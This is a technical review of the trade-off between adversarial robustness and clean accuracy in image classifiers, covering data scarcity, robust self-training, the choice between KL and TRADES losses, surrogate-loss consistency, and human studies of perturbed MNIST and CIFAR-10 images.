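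The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s, much like Nakkiran's first example. One example is enough for standard accuracy on these inputs, and also for robust accuracy if the classifier rounds the features. Images in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust accuracy. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

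Their experiments with subsets of real data agree with the theory. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These results explain why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since a learner with too few examples to become robust could still be accurate.

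### Correct examples that raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images when data are scarce. This is counterintuitive, because adversarial training gives the network correct information, namely that small changes to an image don't change its label.

Their 2019 example is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly above or below one. The output is the nearest whole number plus some noise, so the true function is flat around each whole number and small perturbations do not change its value. With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is almost right on all the common inputs, including whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training example, so it produces a staircase with irregular steps that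 does badly between those examples.

With 25,000 examples, the training set includes every step of the staircase, and adversarial training gives lower error than standard training. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and poor optimisation cannot be the cause of the conflict. When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a flat line, adversarial training had the lower error at every sample size, because the robust function was now also the simple one.

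*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses the effect exactly for noiseless linear regression. In a small version of their example, inputs have three features and the true coefficients are $(1,0,1)$. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1. The attacker may add $(1,1,-1)$ to an input, which never changes the true output because $1+0-1=0$.

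Many models fit one example perfectly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems. Ordinary training gives the coefficients $(0,0,1)$. Adding the perturbed example $(1,1,0)$, with its correct output of 1, to the training data gives $(0.5,0.5,1)$, because the perturbed example requires the first two coefficients to add up to 1 and the smallest solution splits that total evenly.

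If the second feature has nine times the variance of the first, an equal mistake in its coefficient adds nine times as much to the expected squared error. Ordinary training has an expected squared error of 1 on clean data, all of it from the first coefficient. Adding the perturbed example raises this error to $0.25\cdot 1+0.25\cdot 9=2.5$, even though the example is correct and the true function is both accurate and robust.

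Their Theorem 1 gives the change in general. Let $v$ be the part of the true coefficients that the perturbed examples reveal, $w$ the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products between features. Then

$$\text{clean error without the perturbed examples} - \text{clean error with them} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The left part of the sum is the benefit of knowing more and is never negative. The right part can be negative when fitting the revealed part distorts the model in directions that are still unknown. In the small example, the two parts are 2.5 and $-4$. The harm disappears if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if there is enough data to leave nothing unknown.

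The 2020 paper makes the same point by fitting cubic splines to a staircase. Cubic splines are smooth curves that bend as little as possible while passing through the data. Fitting the perturbed points forces the curve to follow each local step, which makes it less accurate at the ends, where examples are rare.

Both papers assume that a perturbation leaves the whole label distribution unchanged, which is stricter than hard-label invariance. Under this assumption, $C$ in Pang and colleagues' notation is zero, and SCORE equals the conventional robust error. The definition of robust error therefore cannot have caused the loss of clean accuracy in these examples. The examples do not show that the definition is harmless on photographs, where the true probabilities may vary. Pang and colleagues accept that scarce data can cause a trade-off even under SCORE.

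### Robust self-training

The remedy the analysis suggests is to keep the robust model close to the ordinary one on typical inputs. Robust self-training, which several groups had proposed in 2019 to raise robust accuracy, does this with unlabelled data. The developer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones, and then adversarially trains a new network on both sets.

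For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the resulting model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. In the three-feature example, the method looks for coefficients that the attacker cannot exploit and whose predictions on typical inputs differ least from those of $(0,0,1)$. It finds $(0.9,0.1,1)$, which has an error of 0.1. The second feature varies more than the first in the unlabelled data, so the method gives the first much more weight.

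The experiments used CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. They measured robust accuracy with a PGD attack, not AutoAttack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD-AT | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
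| Robust self-training with PGD-AT | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding ten times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones raised both clean and robust accuracy with PGD-AT and TRADES. The extra images also helped the standard network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. On that basis, the extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy by about 40%, from 7.9 to 4.6 points with PGD-AT and from 11.2 to 6.7 points with TRADES.

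The labels from the ordinary network matter. Another method used the same unlabelled images only to make predictions constant under perturbation, and it had 56.5% robust accuracy and 83.2% clean accuracy. TRADES had higher clean accuracy without any extra images.

When the attacker instead rotates and shifts the image, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy even without self-training. A network trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts had 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for standard training. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy to 95.8%.

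### Whether the gap closes with more data

If scarce data cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 training images to all 50,000, and found that the loss shrank. They extrapolated that the trade-off should disappear with infinite data.

The runs reported in 2020 used a small network that could fit attacks of at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255. With all 50,000 images, the network had 94.63% clean accuracy after standard training and 92.69% after adversarial training, a loss of about two points. The accuracy loss at 8/255 is several times larger, and these runs do not show whether it would shrink in the same way.

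Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training became harmful as the training set grew, including on MNIST. On the same dataset, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it lowered clean error at small sample sizes and made no difference at large ones. They attribute the discrepancy to how the network's weights were initialised.

A theoretical result by Min and colleagues could reconcile the growing and shrinking gaps in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the perturbations are weak, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero, so the two trends could be different parts of the same curve. If the perturbations are strong enough to change the true answer, the loss persists even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues tested their result only in simulations.

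Training sets have since grown much larger because developers can generate images instead of collecting them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading RobustBench model on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Their model recovered most of the clean accuracy that the 2019 TRADES model had lost, without a new definition of robust error. Its network was also far larger, so the result does not separate the effect of data from that of model size.

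### How far the most robust classifier is from the Bayes classifier

All these arguments assume that the most robust classifier would also be accurate if the model and the data were good enough. Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) proved a version of this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, without relying on hard-label invariance. They consider two classes, allow every possible classifier, and compare the Bayes classifier with the one that minimises the conventional 0-1 robust error.

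The measure is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to class 1, which is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region, within a bounded part of the input space. This distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's decision boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the boundary is smooth.

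The theorem requires that inputs occur everywhere, including between the classes, and that the class probabilities vary smoothly near the boundary. The more probable class must also become more probable at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Hard-label invariance therefore fails near the boundary, and the theorem limits how far that failure can move the optimal classifier.

The unequal Gaussian classes of Dobriban and colleagues are an example of the smooth case. Lowering the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the distance between the Bayes threshold and the most robust classifier's threshold from 0.69 to 0.08. The loss of clean accuracy falls from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.05.

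The trade-off is larger at corners because robust error increases with the length of the boundary, near which the attacker can change the answer. For small budgets, robust error is roughly the ordinary error plus $\epsilon$ times the boundary's length, weighted by how common inputs are there. Rounding off a corner at a scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the boundary term by about $\epsilon r$. It also changes the Bayes classifier's answer in a region with an area of about $r^2$, where that classifier's advantage is about $r$, so ordinary error rises by about $r^3$. The two changes balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt\epsilon$.

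The theorem limits the distance between the two boundaries, but the loss of clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between them and how clear those inputs' labels are. In the Gaussian example, the inputs between the boundaries are ambiguous, so moving the boundary slightly reduces clean accuracy only a little.

The constants also matter for images. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is nearly 1 for 3,072 features at any realistic budget. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constant in the smooth case still grows in proportion to $d$. At a budget of 8/255, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, $\epsilon d$ is about 96, while no two images differ by more than 1 in any value. The bound therefore rules out no classifier unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. It describes behaviour as the budget shrinks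 towards zero, but gives little information about CIFAR-10 at the usual budget.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, in which the same bounds hold with high probability. It adds the assumption that both classes have a positive minimum probability density everywhere in a bounded region, so every possible image in it could carry either label. The number of examples must grow exponentially with the dimension $d$, at least like $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, that is more than $10^{6900}$ examples, ignoring constants. Even the density they would have hoped was enough, one example in every ball of radius $\epsilon$, would take more than $10^{4600}$. Real networks learn from far fewer images because photographs have structure that the theorem ignores, so developers cannot use it to estimate how much data would close the gap.

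## Does the KL loss change decisions or only probabilities?

According to Pang and colleagues, the trade-off arises because training on the conventional robust error produces wrong probabilities, which then reduce accuracy. The two-point example confirmed that the probabilities come out wrong. This does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because a network with wrong probabilities can still make the same decisions as the Bayes classifier.

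### The two-point example with two endings

When the true probabilities are 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B, the model with the lowest conventional error predicts 0.75 at both inputs. It still chooses the more likely class at each, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 75%, the best possible.

If the probability at B drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the best shared prediction is again the mean, 0.65, so the model still predicts class 1 everywhere. But the most probable label at B is now class 0, so the Bayes classifier predicts 1 at A and 0 at B. Its clean accuracy is 75%, compared with 65% for the trained model.

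This loss of accuracy occurs because the attacker can move an input to a place where the true hard label is different, which Pang and colleagues assume cannot happen inside $B(x)$. The KL divergence does not cause it. As in the earlier version with 0.9 and 0.3, the classifier that always answers class 1 has a lower conventional 0-1 error than the Bayes classifier, here 35% against 100%. A developer who could minimise the 0-1 error directly would therefore get the same classifier, with the same 65% clean accuracy.

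Replacing KL divergence with squared error in the conventional error changes neither result, since squared error is also lowest at the mean.

TRADES, by contrast, lets the predictions at A and B differ. Write $a$ and $b$ for the predictions at A and B. With squared error in both terms, the TRADES objective for the first case is, up to a constant factor,

$$(0.9-a)^2+(0.6-b)^2+2\beta\,(a-b)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $a+b=1.5$ and

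$$a-b=\frac{0.3}{1+4\beta}.$$

The difference between the predictions is a fifth of the true difference at $\beta=1$ and a twenty-fifth at $\beta=6$. Using KL divergence in both terms barely changes the predictions, which at $\beta=1$ are about 0.785 and 0.725 instead of 0.78 and 0.72.

In the second case, the predictions are centered on 0.65 and differ by $0.5/(1+4\beta)$. The prediction at B falls below one half, making the decision there correct, only if $\beta$ is below 1/6 (about 0.14 with KL divergence). The table compares the losses, and its last column gives conventional robust accuracy.

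| Training loss | Predictions, truth 0.9 and 0.6 | Clean accuracy | Predictions, truth 0.9 and 0.4 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 0.9 and 0.6 | 75% | 0.9 and 0.4 | 75% | 0% |
| Conventional error, KL or squared error | 0.75 and 0.75 | 75% | 0.65 and 0.65 | 65% | 65% |
| TRADES, squared error, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.857 and 0.643 | 75% | 0.829 and 0.471 | 75% | 0% |
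| TRADES, squared error, $\beta=1$ | 0.78 and 0.72 | 75% | 0.70 and 0.60 | 65% | 65% |
| TRADES, squared error, $\beta=6$ | 0.756 and 0.744 | 75% | 0.66 and 0.64 | 65% | 65% |

In the first case, every loss gives the best possible accuracy, whatever it does to the probabilities. In the second case, every loss that gets B right gives zero robust accuracy.

### When the true hard label is constant

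The first case follows a simple rule. If several distributions all have "cat" as the most probable label, so does any weighted average of them, for any number of classes. But real perturbation sets overlap in long chains, so the minimiser is not always a plain average. Suggala and colleagues proved a more general result for two classes.

Their margin condition is a probabilistic form of hard-label invariance. Under it, there is zero probability of drawing an input that has a neighbour within $\epsilon$ with a different Bayes decision. They then study the clean loss plus $\lambda$ times the extra loss that an attacker can cause, without excluding label-changing perturbations. The attacked prediction has to match the Bayes classifier's decision in Theorem 2 and the observed label in Theorem 3. In both cases, if the margin condition holds and the model can be any function, every minimiser is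 a Bayes classifier. This holds for the 0-1 loss, and for the logistic loss if the true probability of class 1 is always more than some fixed distance $\gamma$ from one half. With $\lambda=1$ and the logistic loss, the objective in Theorem 3 is the one that PGD-AT minimises for two classes.

The argument for that case is short. Let $s$ be the network's log-odds for the Bayes classifier's answer, and let $p$ be the true probability of that answer at the original input. When the observed label is the Bayes answer, the attacker presents the neighbour with the lowest score, $s_{\min}$, and otherwise the one with the highest, $s_{\max}$. The expected loss at the input is

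$$p\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-s_{\min}}\big)+(1-p)\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{s_{\max}}\big).$$

Much as in the proof of Theorem 1, suppose we raise every score below $\xi=\ln\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$, the log-odds of $\tfrac12+\gamma$, to $\xi$. If $s_{\max}$ was already above $\xi$, only the left part changes, and it falls. If both scores were below $\xi$, the right part rises, but the left part falls by more because $p$ is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. A minimiser therefore has no scores below $\xi$, so it gives the correct label a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. In the first two-point case, this lower bound is 0.6 and the actual prediction is 0.75.

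This is a serious problem for the second step of the explanation. Pang and colleagues use hard-label invariance to argue that the usual robustness test is the right one for SCORE. Under the same assumption, conventional adversarial training loses no accuracy when there are two classes, unlimited data and an unrestricted model, although its probabilities are wrong. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and Suggala and colleagues call the extension of this result to several classes straightforward but do not carry it out.

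The same argument limits the errors of a model that comes close to the minimum without reaching it. Raising the scores to $\xi$ increases the loss nowhere. Wherever the attacker can obtain a wrong answer, it lowers the loss by at least

$$c_\gamma=\ln 2-H\big(\tfrac12+\gamma\big),\qquad H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The share of inputs on which the attacker can succeed is therefore at most the excess loss divided by $c_\gamma$. If the true label is always at least 90% certain, $c_\gamma$ is about 0.37, and a network whose loss is 0.01 above the minimum can be wrong under attack on at most 2.7% of inputs. If some labels are only 60% certain, $c_\gamma$ is about 0.02, and the bound rises to half of the inputs. Label ambiguity therefore weakens the guarantee unless the model is perfect.

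Suggala and colleagues also tested the prediction that the clean error of adversarially trained models should fall as the model class grows, because the best such model should approach the Bayes classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets small enough for the margin condition to hold at least approximately, larger adversarially trained networks had lower clean error. Larger networks trained in the ordinary way also had a lower sum of clean and adversarial error. Suggala and colleagues caution that the theorems assume unlimited data and that results may differ with real training sets.

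### When it is not constant

Theorem 4 shows that if no Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition, then above some value of $\lambda$ the minimisers of the 0-1 objective are no longer Bayes classifiers. If every Bayes classifier violates the condition on at least a share $v$ of inputs, each has an objective value of at least $\lambda v/2$, because the attacker can reverse its answer on those inputs and that answer is right at least half the time. The attacker cannot change the answer of a constant classifier, so its objective value is at most 1, which is lower than that of any Bayes classifier once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/v$.

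That threshold is only an upper limit on where the optimal classifier changes. In the second two-point case, all inputs violate the condition, so the theorem guarantees a change above $\lambda=2$, but the constant classifier already does better above about $\lambda=0.13$. The conventional error uses $\lambda=1$, well above that value. The condition also fails for the two equally common Gaussian classes of Dobriban and colleagues, yet the Bayes classifier is still optimal at $\lambda=1$.

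Suggala and colleagues drew points from two squares with sides of length 2 and a gap of 2 between them. The label is class 1 with probability 0.7 in the right square and 0.3 in the left, and the margin condition holds for budgets up to 1. For those budgets, linear classifiers trained on 100,000 samples had a clean error of 30%, the lowest possible. For larger budgets, the clean error rose above 30% when $\lambda$ was large but not when it was small.

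An attacker with a budget $\epsilon$ slightly above 1 can push a share $(\epsilon-1)/2$ of the points across the middle. The Bayes classifier's conventional robust 0-1 error is then $0.3+0.35(\epsilon-1)$, and a constant classifier's is 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the constant classifier becomes the better choice when $\epsilon$ passes about 1.57, and clean accuracy drops by 20 points at once. Morris and colleagues proved that the boundary moves only a little when the budget is small and the true probabilities vary smoothly. Their result doesn't cover the squares, because no inputs occur between the classes and the probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.7.

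### The order of the sum and the maximum

In Theorem 3, the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the observed label, as in PGD-AT. In the formula that Pang and colleagues use for the conventional error, the attacker chooses one perturbation for the whole label distribution. The first version takes the maximum for each label and then averages over the labels, while the second averages first and then takes the maximum.

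They treat the two as the same objective. They acknowledge in their appendix that a sum and a maximum cannot simply be swapped, but argue that a sum and a gradient can, so gradient-based training moves in the same direction for both objectives. That swap is valid at a fixed perturbed input, but the two objectives can take their gradients at different perturbed inputs, so the argument does not show that the directions always match.

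The KL loss can change decisions. Suppose three inputs, W, Z and X, lie in a row, and the attacker can move an input one step along it. W makes up 80% of the data and has a true probability of 0.95 for class 1. Z and X make up 10% each and have a true probability of 0.6 for class 1. Class 1 is the most probable label for all three inputs, so hard-label invariance holds.

With one perturbation for the whole distribution, the lowest loss requires a prediction of 0.88 at W and Z. Z belongs to all three perturbation sets, and 0.88 is the average of the three true probabilities, weighted by how common the inputs are. The worst point for X is then its neighbour Z, because 0.88 is too confident for X's true probability of 0.6. The prediction at X doesn't affect the loss unless it is worse than this, so any value there between about 0.27 and 0.88 gives the same minimal loss. A model that predicts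 0.3 at X is therefore a minimiser, but it answers class 0 there. Its clean accuracy is 86% and its robust accuracy is 76%, whereas both would be 88% if it answered class 1 at X.

With the observed label, the only minimiser predicts 0.88 at all three inputs. A low prediction at X gives a high loss whenever the label is class 1, because the attacker then presents X. Each training image has one label, so the sum over labels has a single term and the two formulas agree on any real training set. The observed-label version is the one that matters in practice, because the average training loss approaches it as the data grow. Theorem 3 applies to this version.

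### Why convex losses can still fail

Another line of research, on the consistency of surrogate losses, seems to contradict Theorem 3. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches the minimum also has a 0-1 error that approaches the minimum. Many convex losses, including the logistic loss, are consistent for ordinary classification. But Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for conventional robust error.

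Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the loss for a score $\alpha$ in favour of the observed label. Under mild assumptions, the loss is consistent for robust error if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\Big]<\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest loss achievable at an input where both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss at a score of zero, which favors neither label. A convex loss always fails this condition, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$.

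Their counterexample, adapted from Meunier and colleagues, uses a ball in which both labels are equally likely at every point and the attacker can move any point to any other. A model that scores every point zero gives the same answer everywhere, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. A second model gives the centre of the ball a score of $1/n$ and every other point $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, its surrogate loss approaches the minimum, but its robust error is 100% for every $n$ because the attacker can always move a point to one where the model gives the wrong answer.

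Theorem 3 excludes this example because the theorem requires the true probabilities to be at least $\gamma$ away from one half. In the bound on imperfect models, $c_\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ does, so the guarantee disappears when a true probability is exactly 50%. When the margin condition holds and $\gamma$ is positive, the bound also covers sequences of models, so the logistic loss is consistent for these distributions. Meunier and colleagues had proved this for the special case in which some classifier has zero robust error.

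Such failures may also be rare. Frank later showed that when the data have a density, consistency holds as long as the most robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". Roughly, this means that the most robust classifiers can differ only in regions where either answer gives the same robust error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites this result in calling the failures "rather atypical". The ball example violates the condition because always answering class 1 and always answering class 0 are equally robust, but any mixture of the two is worse.

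The squared error of Pang and colleagues also fails the condition. For two classes, its average at an ambiguous input is $(1-q)^2+q^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of class 1. This is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$, which corresponds to a score of zero. Any loss that is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities fails for the same reason, because at an ambiguous input those probabilities are both one half.

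The losses that pass behave differently. One example is a sigmoid shifted to the right, $\phi(\alpha)=1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$, which Meunier and colleagues proposed and Frank and Niles-Weed proved consistent. At a 50/50 input, its expected value is lowest when the score goes to plus or minus infinity, so it forces a firm decision. A developer who wants reliable decisions for every distribution would therefore choose a loss that distorts probabilities more than KL divergence does, whereas SCORE aims to distort them less.

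Results for limited models are less settled. According to *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022), Awasthi and colleagues showed that no loss computed at the worst perturbed input is consistent for a certain class of linear models. Meunier and colleagues object that the 0-1 loss in this and related work counts a score of zero as an error for both classes. Convex losses would then be inconsistent even without an attacker.

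### What wrong probabilities cost

People often use a network's probabilities for more than picking the most likely label. Suppose the penalty is 4 for wrongly answering class 1 and 1 for wrongly answering class 0. It is then best to answer class 1 only when its probability is above 0.8. In the first two-point case, a model that predicts the true probabilities answers class 1 at A and class 0 at B, for an average penalty of 0.5 per input. The model that predicts 0.75 everywhere answers class 0 at both points, for an average penalty of 0.75. Hard-label invariance therefore preserves only decisions made at a threshold of one half.

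This is a loss of calibration in a strict sense, which requires the predicted probability to be right at each input. The usual sense only requires that, among inputs to which a model gives 75%, about 75% belong to the class. The model that predicts 0.75 at both A and B is calibrated in the usual sense on clean data, because class 1 occurs 75% of the time overall, but it no longer distinguishes the clear input from the doubtful one. TRADES keeps some of that distinction but is not calibrated in the usual sense. At $\beta=1$ it predicts 0.78 at A and 0.72 at B, where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6.

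Wrong probabilities could also cost clean accuracy when data are limited, because a prediction near one half needs only a small estimation error to produce the wrong decision. Smoothing moves the prediction at A from 0.9 to 0.75, closer to the threshold, but it moves the prediction at B from 0.6 to 0.75, further away. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the errors. Suppose that a network's estimates have normally distributed errors, independent at A and B if it learns the true probabilities and shared if it learns the smoothed value:

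| Standard deviation of the error | Clean accuracy lost, true probabilities | Clean accuracy lost, smoothed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 5.3 points |

With small errors, nearly all the wrong decisions occur at B, so smoothing helps. With larger errors, the smoothed model also gets A wrong fairly often, and a wrong decision at A reduces accuracy four times as much as one at B.

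The over-smoothing that Pang and colleagues describe could therefore lower or raise clean accuracy on a finite training set, and their theorems do not establish which. With ten classes, the gap in probability between the top two labels may be much smaller than in this example, so smaller errors could change a decision.

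## Do true labels change inside the perturbation set?

If the true hard label is constant in every perturbation set, conventional adversarial training with enough data gives the right decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring distances between differently labelled images, asking people to label perturbed images, and estimating how much the classes overlap. The results conflict, partly because the tests differ in how they define the true label of a perturbed image.

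### Distances between labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Two perturbation sets can overlap only if their centres are at most twice the perturbation budget apart.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels |
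|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, has a few similar exceptions.

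They also proved that if every two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the true class remains at least as close as any other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ can be as large as 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation size.

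This settles the question for the 50,000 training images, where nothing forces a conflict between robustness and accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence about photographs in general. Yang and colleagues concede that the classes may be closer together in the full distribution, but argue that images that close to another class must be too rare to appear in the test sets. That inference is sound. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within twice the perturbation budget of a differently labelled training image, so the share of new photographs that are is probably below 0.03%. But a photograph's perturbation set could still contain many images of another class that are missing from a training set of this size.

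Random noise passes the same test. Suppose someone generates 60,000 CIFAR-10-sized images by drawing every colour value at random, and labels each with a coin flip. The closest pair with different labels would typically be about 0.92 apart, over four times the CIFAR-10 figure, although no classifier could label new images better than chance. Two such images nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, whatever their labels.

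CIFAR-10 is also a cleaned-up selection of photographs, but some of its labels are still uncertain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (the Bayes-error paper) objects to the separation argument on this ground, noting that over a third of CIFAR-10 images had no single fixed label after people relabelled them for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Such disagreement means that the true probabilities are not all 0 or 1, but it doesn't mean that the most probable label changes nearby.

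### Digits that people relabel

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked directly for small perturbations that change the label people would give an image but leave a classifier's answer the same. Gosch and colleagues later called this failure over-robustness when it occurs in graphs.

For a given MNIST digit, their attack searches the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and uses that image to build the perturbation. It does not use a classifier. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen test digits for each type of perturbation limit and also made some perturbations by hand. A perturbation succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

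| Perturbation | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

These figures are lower bounds, because a failed attempt doesn't rule out a better perturbation. The jump from 37% to 88% at the same budget shows how much the figures depend on the search.

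Each MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from every training image of another digit, so after a change of 0.3 it is still at least 0.51 away from all of them. Yet people read about a quarter of the altered digits as something else. Pixel distance to the nearest known example of a class is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would see that class.

One network in the study was mathematically proven to give the original label under every perturbation of up to 0.4 for 87% of test digits. On the altered digits, it agreed with the human labellers 60% of the time for the automatic attack and 12% for the handmade one, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. It disagreed with them because its proven robustness made it keep the original label after the digit had changed.

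However, this doesn't explain any loss of clean accuracy. A smudged 3 that people read as a 5 can lower a classifier's clean accuracy only if images like it also occur in the clean test set, and on MNIST adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are also about ten times the one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task with networks that withstood sizeable perturbations. They expected the same problem on harder tasks once robust networks existed for them.

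Shrinking the perturbation budget replaces one error with another. If the smallest change that alters a digit's label is 0.3, a classifier that is robust beyond 0.3 will ignore that change, and one that is robust only to smaller changes can still be fooled by larger ones that people would consider meaningless. A measure of distance that matched human judgement would avoid both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label every image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

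### Attacked photographs at 8/255

Networks robust enough for this test on CIFAR-10 arrived later. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a curve to the results. With perfect synthetic images the curve is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The fit gives $E = 0.48$. Their conversion from loss to robust accuracy turns this into 89.8%, and they predict a plateau near 90%. A second formula that they fitted gives $E = 0.52$, which converts to 86.8%. The plateau is an extrapolation of more than ten points in either case, because their best network has 73.71% robust accuracy. They estimate that reaching human performance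 would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To find out why the curve levels off, they took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average. If these people also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

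The match is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.46% is not how people would perform against attacks aimed at them, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. People also misread some of the clean versions of the same images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. If that means percentage points, they misread about 11% of the clean versions, and if it means a proportion, about 15%. The attack therefore accounts for errors on only about 6% of the test set.

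An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and a majority of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object. Clear label changes therefore make up a little under 3% of the test set, and ambiguous images a little over 4%.

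Both 3% and 7% are below the 10% that Chowdhury and Urner's bound requires before label changes could explain a ten-point loss of clean accuracy, but both are probably underestimates. AutoAttack looks for images that fool the network, and nobody searched the perturbation sets of the other 7,371 photographs for images that would fool a person. That kind of search made a large difference on MNIST.

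The study is also small. Three of its four labellers were members of the research team, and the fourth was GPT-4, which labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly. The team published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could check the estimates. By contrast, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged CIFAR-10 images still recognisable at a budget of 16/255 and the class severely altered only at 30/255, though it did not base this on a human study. The choice of network may explain part of the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks fool people more easily when they are made against networks that have been made robust. An attack that looks like faint noise can fool a weak network, but to fool a robust one it has to start changing the picture itself.

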